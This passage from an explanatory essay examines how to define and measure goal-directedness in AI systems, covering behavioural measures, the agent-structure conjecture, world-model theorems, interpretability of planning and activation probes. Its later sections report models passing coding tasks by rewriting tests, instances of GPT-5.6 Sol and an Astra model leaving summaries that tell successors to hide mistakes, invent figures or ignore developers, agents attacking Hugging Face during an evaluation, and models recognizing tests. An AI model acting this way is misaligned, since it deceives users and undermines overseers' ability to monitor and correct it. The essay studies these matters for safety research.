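In the paper's example, a mouse sees the cheese and goes toward it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth $-1$. The best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of $-0.50$, compared with $-0.69$ for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has the maximum goal-directedness of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

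For programs A and B, the result depends on what the analyst records. If she includes the light, following it is the only optimal policy, and both programs get the full 0.69 nats. If she records only the cheese and the turns, she sees the mouse go to the cheese nine times in ten, and the result is 0.37 nats. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend reading the number as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A low value may only mean that the analyst has left out the variable the system cares about. A high value can also be uninformative, because any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. Computing a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would therefore tell a researcher little.

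After the light is rewired, program A goes to the empty corridor nine times in ten, and given what the light shows, its turn is always the worst one. MEG still gives it 0.69 nats, because a negative $\beta$ predicts a system that reliably does the worst thing as well as a positive $\beta$ predicts one that does the best. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can put a minus sign on the score whenever a policy does worse than chance. A would then score $-0.69$, and B, whose map is up to date, would score $+0.69$. Before the rewiring, A and B would get the same score on any version of the measure.

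They also prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward the distant outcome. This could help with detecting long-term goals, because an evaluator doesn't have to wait for the distant outcome to find evidence that the system is pursuing something.

Their experiments are small. In a windy grid world of 4 by 10 squares, a simulated agent tries to reach a goal square without ending up on a cliff. When they made the best policy act at random more often, from 10% to 90% of the time, its measured goal-directedness fell toward zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge, measured goal-directedness toward the stated reward also fell. The agent still behaved optimally, but success at an easy task is weak evidence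 of trying. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility function that fitted best, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the stated one described that behavior better.

This is an advantage over counting successes, but MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. The calculation requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be infeasible for large problems, and it describes only the situations in which the system was observed. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in a first move that leads them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that if researchers could reverse-engineer what networks learn, they might be able to identify which variables a system's goals involve, with results that still hold when its situation changes. For now, they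 consider it more tractable to study behavior.

### What counts as success

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model uses its abilities toward a given goal. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that require gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. They measured each model's abilities on separate subtasks, then compared its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should allow. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, and motivational prompts changed the results only moderately.

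The comparison distinguishes lack of skill from lack of effort. Suppose a mouse's light is right 90% of the time, so the mouse could find the cheese in 90% of runs, but it does so in only 70%. Chance would give 50%, so the mouse has realized half of the possible gain. A second mouse, whose light is right only 70% of the time, would find the cheese just as often by making full use of its light. Yudkowsky's measure gives both mice the same score.

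Measuring an agent by what it achieves requires deciding what counts as success, and that decision can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks, each with tests that the program must pass. It solves 40 as intended, fails 30, and passes the other 30 by rewriting the tests. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and about 57% (40 out of 70) if the runs in which it cheated are left out.

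An evaluator who wants to know how much work the model can be trusted with should presumably count cheating as failure. One who worries about systems that achieve their goals by means nobody intended has a reason to count it as success, because the model reached an outcome that the scoring rewards. Models that recognize a test complicate this further, since they may behave differently outside it. In Yudkowsky's formula, the two evaluators would be using different preference orderings, and the runs don't determine which ordering to use.

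## Whether goal-directed behaviour implies a goal-directed structure

A system that succeeds in many unfamiliar situations seems to need some knowledge of its surroundings and some way to use it. If capable behavior guarantees a world model and a planner, structural and performance-based definitions apply to the same systems, and a developer could infer the structure from test results. Otherwise, some systems meet only one kind of definition, and researchers have to decide which kind they need.

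### Behavior from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as a person until the stored conversations run out, but without reasoning about what to say. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior.

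Any agent can be replaced by a table in the same way if its runs have finitely many steps and each step has finitely many possible inputs. Its policy is then a finite list that gives an action for every history, which a table can store. A table copied from a skilled planner gets the same outcomes as the planner, so it gets the same score on any measure of performance. But it isn't an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it never searches. The robot mouse's program B works out its turns from a map and stored numbers. The table for program B is the same as program A and has two rows: light left, go left; light right, go right.

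The usual reply is that most such tables are too large to exist. Suppose a system receives one 8-bit input at each of ten steps, which means 256 possible inputs each time. A table of full histories needs

$$256^{10} = 2^{80} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}$$

rows for the tenth step alone. At one byte per row, it would take up about 600 billion times as much memory as a network with a trillion two-byte parameters, and an eleventh step would multiply the number of rows by 256. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* makes this point about trained networks, whose memory and training data are both limited. Matching new situations to familiar ones, it argues, stops working when good responses can't be interpolated from a fairly small stock of examples.

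This rules out giant tables, but not short programs that behave well without planning. If the mouse faces ten junctions in a row, a table of light histories needs 1,024 rows for the last turn, all of which follow from the rule "go where the light points". Compressing the table therefore gives program A again, which has no map and no values. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) gives the better-known example of a program that gets through any loop-free maze, however large, by keeping to the left-hand wall.

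A defender of the implication can also argue that a lookup table of good moves probably has a planner somewhere in its history, because nobody could fill it in without working out which moves are good. Kenton and colleagues' causal test treats a thermostat in a similar way, counting it as an agent only together with the process that created it. But this reply concerns the table's origin, not its structure. A developer who wants to know whether a network will plan after release isn't helped by learning that something else planned beforehand.

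### The search for a theorem

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, which traces the idea's history, calls the positive answer a "pre-formal conjecture".

John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, wrote that a proof would have to show that a system that robustly steers faraway parts of the world into a relatively small set of states very likely contains a world model and a search process. The probability would have to approach 1 as the system grows larger or better at optimizing. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered a $5,000 bounty for settling the question.

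Wentworth defines a search process as a component that accepts any of a broad range of problems and returns a solution, and that exchanges nothing else with the rest of the system, rather than as a loop that lists actions and scores each one. The world model must also be a separate component that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. He doesn't accept a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, which excludes theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. He also wouldn't accept a proof that assumes the system can see the whole state of the world.

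Rice's theorem says that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. Wentworth argues that this does not refute the conjecture, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. He says a proof can use any framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks, much as Gödel's incompleteness proof carries over from one system of arithmetic to any other that is expressive enough. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants a usable result, but it makes the conjecture hard to refute. Wentworth himself says a counterexample might only convince him that he had left something out of the problem's description.

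Alex Flint, whose definition of optimizing systems appeared earlier, offered several counterexamples in the comments. A virus released into a large population steers people toward coughing. A computer programmed to exploit a security flaw takes over other machines across the internet. Neither contains a world model or a planner. Another commenter answered that neither steers robustly, because immune systems adapt and programmers patch flaws. A planner, by this argument, would look for another flaw. He found a species that spreads and evolves more puzzling. Natural selection has something like a world model in the organisms' DNA and something like very short-sighted planning in the choice of mates, though both descriptions need caveats.

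Flint then described a computer that sends out simple robots each day and makes more copies of whichever did best. It improves its robots without any obvious model or plan. To speed this up, an engineer trains a model to predict how well a robot design will perform, and has the computer search for designs with high predicted performance. The model and the search are now easy to identify, but the computer was already improving its robots without them.

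Flint's main objection is to treating the world model and the search for a plan as separate components. One agent might first form a world model and then search for a plan, doing both by gradient descent. Flint claims that another agent can reach the same plan without storing a model. It starts with some plan and repeatedly samples a few candidate models, scores how well each fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan a little according to each model, weighting each adjustment by that model's score.

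Suppose the mouse has followed the light ten times and found the cheese nine times. It considers two candidate models, one in which the light is right 90% of the time and one in which it is right 10% of the time. The probability of that record is proportional to $0.9^9 \times 0.1$ under the first model and $0.1^9 \times 0.9$ under the second, which is about 43 million times smaller. Following the light is better than going against it under the first model and worse by the same amount under the second, so the mouse's plan shifts toward following the light, without any memory cell ever holding the light's estimated reliability.

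The mouse example shows that an inspector could look for a stored world model in an agent and find none. It doesn't show that an agent can do without modeling, because the mouse still uses the evidence to compare models. Flint adds that the mixed version generally needs more computation, and that it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modeling from planning. For safety research, such a proof might be more useful than a result about every possible agent, since developers have reasons to build efficient systems.

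A system can also have a goal-directed structure without behaving in a goal-directed way. Flint points out that a very general modeling and planning algorithm, run on an ordinary computer connected to sensors and motors, could be too slow to do anything interesting. It would have the structure of an agent but achieve nothing. So even a proof of Wentworth's conjecture wouldn't make the structural and performance-based definitions equivalent.

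### What a formal version would say

Altair's post, which came out of a research project with six teammates, sets out the mathematical objects that a theorem would need. A policy $\pi$ receives an observation, updates its memory and outputs an action, and then the environment updates in turn. Let $\mathrm{perf}(\pi, t)$ be how well the policy has done by step $t$ across a whole class of environments, and let $\mathrm{len}(\pi)$ be the length of its description. Setting a minimum performance $r$ and a maximum length $n$ leaves the policies

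$$\mathrm{POL}(t, r, n) = \{\pi \mid \mathrm{perf}(\pi, t) \ge r,\ \mathrm{len}(\pi) \le n\}.$$

The limit on length removes the giant tables. A further function, $\mathrm{struct}(\pi)$, gives the policy's degree of agent structure, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent with a world model, a planner and a representation of values. If $\delta$ is the policy's shortfall from ideal performance, the hoped-for theorem would supply a function $\epsilon$ such that every remaining policy satisfies

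$$\mathrm{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - \epsilon(t, \delta, n).$$

The theorem is trivially true when $\epsilon = 1$. It would be informative if $\epsilon$ approached zero as runs grew longer and the shortfall shrank. A developer could then use her network's size, run length and performance to calculate the least agent structure it could have.

The length limit has to be loose enough to allow an agent, or there may be no capable policy left. But program A is shorter than program B, so any limit that allows B also allows A. Only poor performance in some other environment can rule out A, so a theorem of this form depends heavily on the choice of environments. Altair makes the same point about mazes without loops. If the class of environments contained only these mazes, the wall-following program would pass every filter.

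The post leaves both $\mathrm{perf}$ and $\mathrm{struct}$ undefined and says that the statement is too imprecise to be true or false, so it isn't yet even a conjecture. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page, last edited in March 2026, still presents it as a question. Dovetail would welcome either answer. A proof would let people bound how agentic a system is from its external behaviour. A disproof would mean that some systems perform reliably in many environments without being agents in the structural sense, and Dovetail expects those systems to be less dangerous. They could still do harm, as Ngo's example of an AI that accumulates power by trading on the stock market suggests.

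### The theorem on world models

Altair also lists weaker claims that someone might prove first. One is that policies that perform well end up containing a model of their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something close to this for one class of environments.

The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state, and that the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, written $P_{ss'}(a)$, never changes. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must have at least two actions. The agent takes a goal as an input and acts deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent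 must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible policy, where $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate.

The proof extracts $P_{ss'}(a)$ by offering the agent choices between goals. Kenton and colleagues' mouse on ice reaches the corridor it chose 75% of the time. Suppose an experimenter doesn't know this figure but can give the mouse goals. She asks it to choose left at the junction 20 times, and to either beep or stay silent before it starts. If it beeps, it succeeds if it reaches the left corridor at most $k$ times, and if it stays silent, it succeeds if it gets there more than $k$ times. She repeats this for every $k$ from 0 to 20.

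| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ arrivals | Chance of more than $k$ arrivals | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.383 | 0.617 | stay silent |
| 15 | 0.585 | 0.415 | beep |
| 16 | 0.775 | 0.225 | beep |

An optimal mouse switches from silence to beeping at $k = 15$, so the experimenter estimates the probability as $15/20 = 0.75$ without watching the mouse walk on the ice. If she allows a failure rate of 0.3, the mouse may pick the worse option when it is at least 70% as likely to succeed as the better one. This is allowed at $k = 15$, since $0.415/0.585 \approx 0.71$, but not at 14 or 16. The switch then comes at 15 or 16, and her estimate is 0.75 or 0.80.

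In general, write $p$ for the true probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ and $\hat p$ for the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is never larger than

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.75 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 at depth 20 and at most 0.014 at depth 2,000. Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate. At depth 2,000, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy still reveals the probability to within 0.043.

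The theorem's error bound is weak for rare events. If the ice breaks once in a thousand steps, the bound at depth 20 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.011, more than ten times the probability of a break. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without distinguishing a rare accident from an impossible one, although safety analysts often care most about rare accidents.

The theorem implies nothing about agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the very next state without its policy containing any information about the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not by how much. This is why the experimenter couldn't tell from the mouse's turns at the original junction whether it had stored 0.9 or 0.99. The experimenter's series of goals avoids this problem by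 changing what the probability has to be compared with.

They also tested the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions, trained on varying amounts of experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. This is encouraging for the method, but the environment was much smaller than anything a language model deals with.

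Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. For random agents, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options does at least half as well as the best policy even though its choices carry no information. Cifuentes also showed that for deterministic agents a much smaller set of goals is enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences.

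In the extension to hidden states, the agent's choices reveal how the states change even when every state looks the same to it. This works because the goals refer to the real states and set no deadline. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random and will eventually meet the required situations, perhaps without ever knowing that it has succeeded. Cifuentes says that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The extension therefore removes Wentworth's objection to fully visible environments, but it relies on goals that few practical agents would have.

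### Whether an extractable model is a model inside

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. For example, a list with 21 rows is enough to answer the 21 questions put to the mouse: "stay silent" for $k$ from 0 to 14 and "beep" for $k$ from 15 to 20. A program that looks up its answer in this list and then keeps choosing left gives the best possible answer every time. The experimenter can extract 0.75 from the program, but no row contains that number, and nothing in the program predicts where the mouse will end up.

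A second mouse could store 0.75 and compute the chances from it. The two mice give the same answers, but an engineer would have to update them differently if the ice became more slippery. If the mouse now reaches the chosen corridor only half the time, the switch moves to $k = 10$. In the second mouse, the engineer changes one number, which updates all its answers, including those about 30 attempts. In the first mouse, she has to rewrite five rows, and the list still has no answer for 30 attempts.

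So extractability shows that the policy contains enough information for somebody else to build a model, but not that a model is present in the sense most structural definitions require. Richens and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that an agent's activations must encode the model too, since they determine the policy. That is correct, but the same reasoning applies to the list. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, the theorem doesn't establish that the system uses the state as a belief, and by Wentworth's standard it would count as a result about behavior.

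The reply about table size strengthens the case for a real internal model. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes, so no physical table could cover them all. An agent that handled all of them would need a compact way to produce its answers, and storing the probabilities is an obvious candidate. But this conclusion comes from the limits on memory, not from the proof, which uses only $n$ goals for each probability, few enough to fit in a table.

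The theorem also does not show that an agent has a goal of its own, because the experimenter supplies the goals. It bears on only one of the five parts in Dovetail's model of an agent, the world model, and leaves open whether the agent contains values and planning. It still goes further than the older good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the claim that every good controller contains a model. According to Richens and colleagues, the older theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimizes the disorder of its environment acts deterministically, and such a controller may do the same thing in every state.

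A variant of the theorem assumes that the agent has a world model and chooses nearly optimally according to it. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own probabilities rather than the true ones, within the same error. For a mouse that overestimates its grip on the ice, it would return the overestimate. This could be useful for finding false beliefs, but it can't show whether agents have world models, because it assumes that they do.

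### Planning inside trained networks

Experimenters can look for the missing evidence in the network itself, using probes and interventions like those Herrmann and Levinstein discuss for beliefs. A successful probe shows only that the information is available, as in the list of 21 answers, so experimenters also alter the activations to test whether the network uses that information.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no planner. Using probes, the researchers could nevertheless find, for each square of the board, the directions in which the network was going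 to walk and push boxes. When they altered the activations to represent a different route, the network tended to take that route. Its plans grew from the boxes and the marked squares at the same time, resembling a two-way search. It also performed better when given extra computing steps before its first move, which wouldn't be expected of a collection of fixed responses.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, examines the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the program's usual separate search. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Changing the activations at certain squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's next move. The network therefore represents a future move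 and uses it to choose the present one. This look-ahead is a narrower ability than Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The study doesn't show that the network compares several lines of play by an explicit objective.

Language models also plan at least a few words ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Before starting the second line, the model already represented candidate words to end it, such as "rabbit". When the experimenters suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They could also make it write toward a word they chose. The words in the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending, so the planned ending influenced how the model wrote the rest of the line. But this plan covered only one line of verse, and developers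 have since far surpassed the model, so the result is little evidence about plans that extend over days of work.

Other work has found only shortcuts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the procedure language models use to do arithmetic. They found small groups of neurons that each recognized a simple pattern in the numbers and promoted answers that fit it. Together, these rules of thumb explained most of the correct answers, and the researchers found no general method of the kind taught in school. The models' arithmetic thus came from something between a table and an algorithm, as critics of the conjecture would predict. The title of a March 2026 post on LessWrong's list similarly describes language models as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits.

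These findings are compatible, because a network can plan in one task and rely on shortcuts in another. Training can produce planning in networks that have no built-in planner, so such networks can do more than match patterns. But a network can do well at a task without having a general procedure for it, so a high score alone isn't evidence of planning.

Richens and colleagues warn of a circularity in the use of interventions. Experimenters often take a system to have a world model only if its behavior changes sensibly when they alter its representation of the world. But a system that reacts sensibly to such changes must already have something like a causal model. This circularity is not a problem when testing whether a given network has a model, but it would be for a proof that all capable agents have one if the proof assumed such reactions.

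For large models, the most telling experiment would combine interventions with unfamiliar tasks. An experimenter could alter one represented fact, such as that a certain door is locked, and check whether the model revises every plan that depends on it, including kinds of plans that did not appear in training. She could then alter the represented goal and check whether the plans change while the model's predictions about the door stay the same. Success on both would be strong evidence of a world model and a goal that work together, even if, as Flint suggests, no inspector could cleanly separate them. If each plan had to be altered separately, as the rows of the list did, the model would be getting its results without that structure. For a model that writes out its reasoning, the experimenter would have to intervene on the text as well as the activations, because the model may carry out the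 search in its text over the course of a run.

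## How much can be known before a system runs

Probing a network and altering its activations both require running it, so a developer who wants to know in advance what a system will pursue has to work from facts that exist before the run. A structural definition helps her only if she can find the facts it refers to and those facts determine what the system will pursue. Either condition can fail, even when she has the complete source code.

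### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly tell from source code alone, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given nontrivial property. The function is defined by which output, if any, the program produces for each input. A property is nontrivial if some programs compute functions with it and others don't.

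The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone had a checker that could read any program and determine whether it makes the robot mouse follow the light. Take any other program $M$ and any input $w$, and write a new program for the mouse, where $x$ is what the light shows and $A$ is the two-line program that follows it:

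$$Q_{M,w}(x):\quad \text{run } M \text{ on } w, \text{ discard the result, then return } A(x).$$

The mouse follows the light if $M$ stops on $w$, and otherwise sits at the junction forever. The checker's answer about $Q_{M,w}$ would therefore reveal whether $M$ stops on $w$, and Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program and input. The same construction works for any property that a program with no output lacks. If such a program has the property, one applies the construction to the property's negation instead.

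The theorem doesn't apply directly to a structural definition that separates programs A and B, because the two programs compute the same function. It applies more directly to performance-based definitions, because how often a mouse finds the cheese depends only on the function its program computes.

Structural definitions differ in how easily they can be checked before a system runs. A text search can settle whether a file contains the number 0.9, because that is a syntactic question. Hubinger and colleagues require that an optimizer actually search, and a file can contain a search routine that never runs. Deciding whether a given line of code will ever run leads back to Turing's halting problem, because if the line comes after an instruction to run machine $M$ on input $w$, the program reaches it only if $M$ halts. Rice's theorem doesn't cover their definition, but the argument behind the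 theorem still applies.

The theorem excludes only a procedure that is right about every possible program, so developers can still work out a good deal about particular programs. If every run stops after a fixed number of steps and each step has finitely many possible inputs, a procedure can check every possible run. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a person could in principle compute what it would write in a text of limited length. If the model can also run code and save notes elsewhere, the limit has to cover the programs it runs too.

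A proof about one program can also cover many cases. The inequality for program B's turn, for example, covers every stored reliability above one half, so nobody has to run B with each value. A checker can also leave some cases undecided. Some compilers reject any program they can't verify, including harmless ones, and a developer could decide to run only programs that pass. That rule would exclude many useful neural networks, because training selects weights for their results and not for how easily people can verify them.

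### Facts that are fixed but unknown

In practice, limited computing power constrains a developer more than undecidability does. A fact can be fixed before a run without anyone knowing it, and people can know how to compute it without having enough computing power to do so.

Suppose an engineer adds a password to program A. The mouse goes through 256 junctions and records whether each light showed left or right. It then applies a cryptographic hash function to the record, which is easy to compute but which nobody knows how to reverse except by guessing. If the result matches a number in the code, the mouse turns away from the light from then on. The engineer produced that number by hashing a sequence she chose and has since deleted.

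The code determines which sequence sets off the change, but nobody can work out which one it is. A tester who tried a billion sequences per second for the age of the universe would get through about $2^{88}$ of the $2^{256}$ possibilities, with less than a 1 in $10^{50}$ chance of finding it. But someone who reads the code learns within a minute that the mouse has a second mode and what it does in that mode, and can delete the mode without knowing the sequence. This structural fact is useful even though it doesn't allow a full prediction. In a neural network, the reader might miss the second mode, because nobody has labeled the weights that hold it.

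Even when a system is fully open to inspection, predicting its behavior can take more computation than is feasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, too many to test one by one. Complexity theorists have also proved that for some programs, no method of finding the result is much faster than running the program.

Developers usually run a copy of a system first in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain its effects. They learn about the system before releasing it, but Filan wanted to recognize a dangerous program without running it at all. A test run can also do harm, as it did in July 2026, when agents taking part in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the attack that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models and should train frontier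 models without live internet access.

### Goals that arrive during a run

Even a complete understanding of the weights may not reveal what a language model will pursue in a given run. The same weights can plan a holiday or audit accounts, depending on the prompt. A model can also pick up an aim from examples in its context, notes it saved earlier, a web page returned by a tool, or another agent, as in the Hugging Face attack. One can therefore object that such a system has no particular goal until the run is under way, so inspecting the weights would not find one.

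OpenAI has published cases in which a model received instructions through notes written by an earlier instance of itself. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the model writes a summary and a new instance continues from it. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol used these summaries to tell their successors to conceal mistakes or misbehavior. One agent that couldn't find certain historical figures proposed inventing plausible ones and admitting this only if the user asked. OpenAI detected this kind of behavior in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training Sol and 0.27% while training GPT-6 Astra.

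On July 18, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions unrelated to its task into 27 summaries. In one, it told the next instance to ignore the developers' messages. OpenAI discovered this on August 9. Mediafax also reports that agents in separate training runs read one another's notes through an internal file system and used them to improve their answers. An instance that reads a summary with such instructions can have the same weights as one that reads an honest summary, yet start work with a different aim.

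A defender of structural definitions can reply that the weights fix how a model responds to such summaries. Let $w$ be the weights and $c$ the context, meaning everything the model has received so far. The goal it pursues is then

$$g = F_w(c),$$

and although $g$ depends on the context, the function $F_w$ is fixed before any run begins. Suppose a third mouse program, C, reads a card at the start of each run. If the card says "cheese", C gives cheese a value of 1, and otherwise it gives cheese a value of $-1$. Anyone who has read C knows both of the goals it can have, and when it will have each, before seeing a card.

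This reply is correct that the weights fix a system's dispositions, including any disposition to obey a note that says "hide your mistakes", even if no such note ever turns up. But before releasing a system, a developer needs to know that $F_w(c)$ is harmless for every context $c$ the system is likely to meet. She can establish that for C because one short rule covers all possible cards. She can't read a large language model's rule off its weights, because researchers can interpret only parts of them.

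So she has to sample. If she tests $n$ contexts and never sees a harmful goal, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$, which for 10,000 tests is 3 in 10,000. If the true rate is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 tests will reveal no harmful goal, but the system will still pursue one in about 100 of every 100 million conversations.

Even these figures assume that the test contexts resemble the ones that arise in use. Summaries by earlier instances and messages from other agents depend on what the system does over a long period, so she can collect realistic ones only by letting it run for that long. OpenAI met this problem with a model it had trained for long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that existing tests hadn't captured. The company paused access and built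 new tests from those failures before restoring limited access.

The function from contexts to goals is thus a structural fact that people currently learn about almost entirely by running the system. It can still be useful as a definition, but it loses much of the advantage structural definitions were supposed to have, which was to give the developer an answer before the system had done anything.

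### Measuring agency from activations

Since the weights are hard to read, some researchers hope to read the activations instead. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose that regulators use activations to measure and limit agency. They divide agency into three dimensions that appear often in the literature. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it proceeds without human oversight, and goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

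For each dimension $d$, developers would train a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, on scenarios with several steps. This reader probe would give the system a score. A second probe would supply a direction $v_{d,\ell}$ in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ of the network, and the system would move its own activations in that direction while it runs:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_d\, v_{d,\ell}.$$

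A controller would adjust $\alpha_d$ until the reader's score reached a target between $-1$ and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". An assistant for researchers might get a high setting for independence and a low one for rigidity. Regulators could require tests before release, set limits for particular industries and prohibit systems above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher scores. Boddy and Joseph argue that a deceptive model can manipulate its outputs more easily than its activations.

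They trained no probes and say that their approach still needs empirical validation. Suppose one run in 10,000 had a harmful goal, and a probe for such goals matched the 92% accuracy of the probe that predicted chess moves, on both harmful and harmless runs. In a million runs, the probe would catch 92 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 80,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 870 would be correct. Like the probes for truth, this probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies the goal in its training examples.

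False alarms matter less if a second stage reviews the alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses classifiers that inspect activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, but an agent may already have acted by then.

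Experiments on models' recognition that they are being tested have gone further than the agency proposal. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) summarize several of them in *EvalDetectBench*. One team used linear probes to detect this recognition in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, and another found that it grows predictably with scale in four families of open models. Others changed safety-relevant behavior by strengthening or removing the corresponding directions in the activations, which suggests that the models use the information.

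None of this evidence is structural in the strict sense, because activations exist only during a run. A definition can still refer to the activations that the weights would produce, but each measurement covers only the context in which it was taken. An agency score would describe a model's behavior only in the regulator's scenarios, and a model that scored low there might score high after days of work with notes from other agents. The score would also omit the content of the goal, so a system that persists in keeping a power grid running could score the same as one that persists in evading its monitors.

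### Models that recognize tests

Performance-based definitions have a similar problem. Before release, the only outcomes available come from tests, so the developer has to assume that the system will behave the same way in use. This assumption is unsafe if the system can tell when it is being tested.

Developers first noticed by accident that models can recognize when they are being tested. During one test in 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote that someone might have inserted an odd sentence as a joke or to check its attention. A year later Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some runs. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model they had trained against covert rule-breaking broke fewer rules but also reasoned more often about being tested, so some of the improvement may have been confined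 to tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned suspecting a test in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. Li and colleagues point out that these figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it does.

Li and colleagues therefore asked models directly. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and had 12 models classify each as one or the other. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, such as whether someone was likely to use the output or to grade it. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well with one model can fail with another. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

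They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best in every closed-source family. Developers have since released stronger models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

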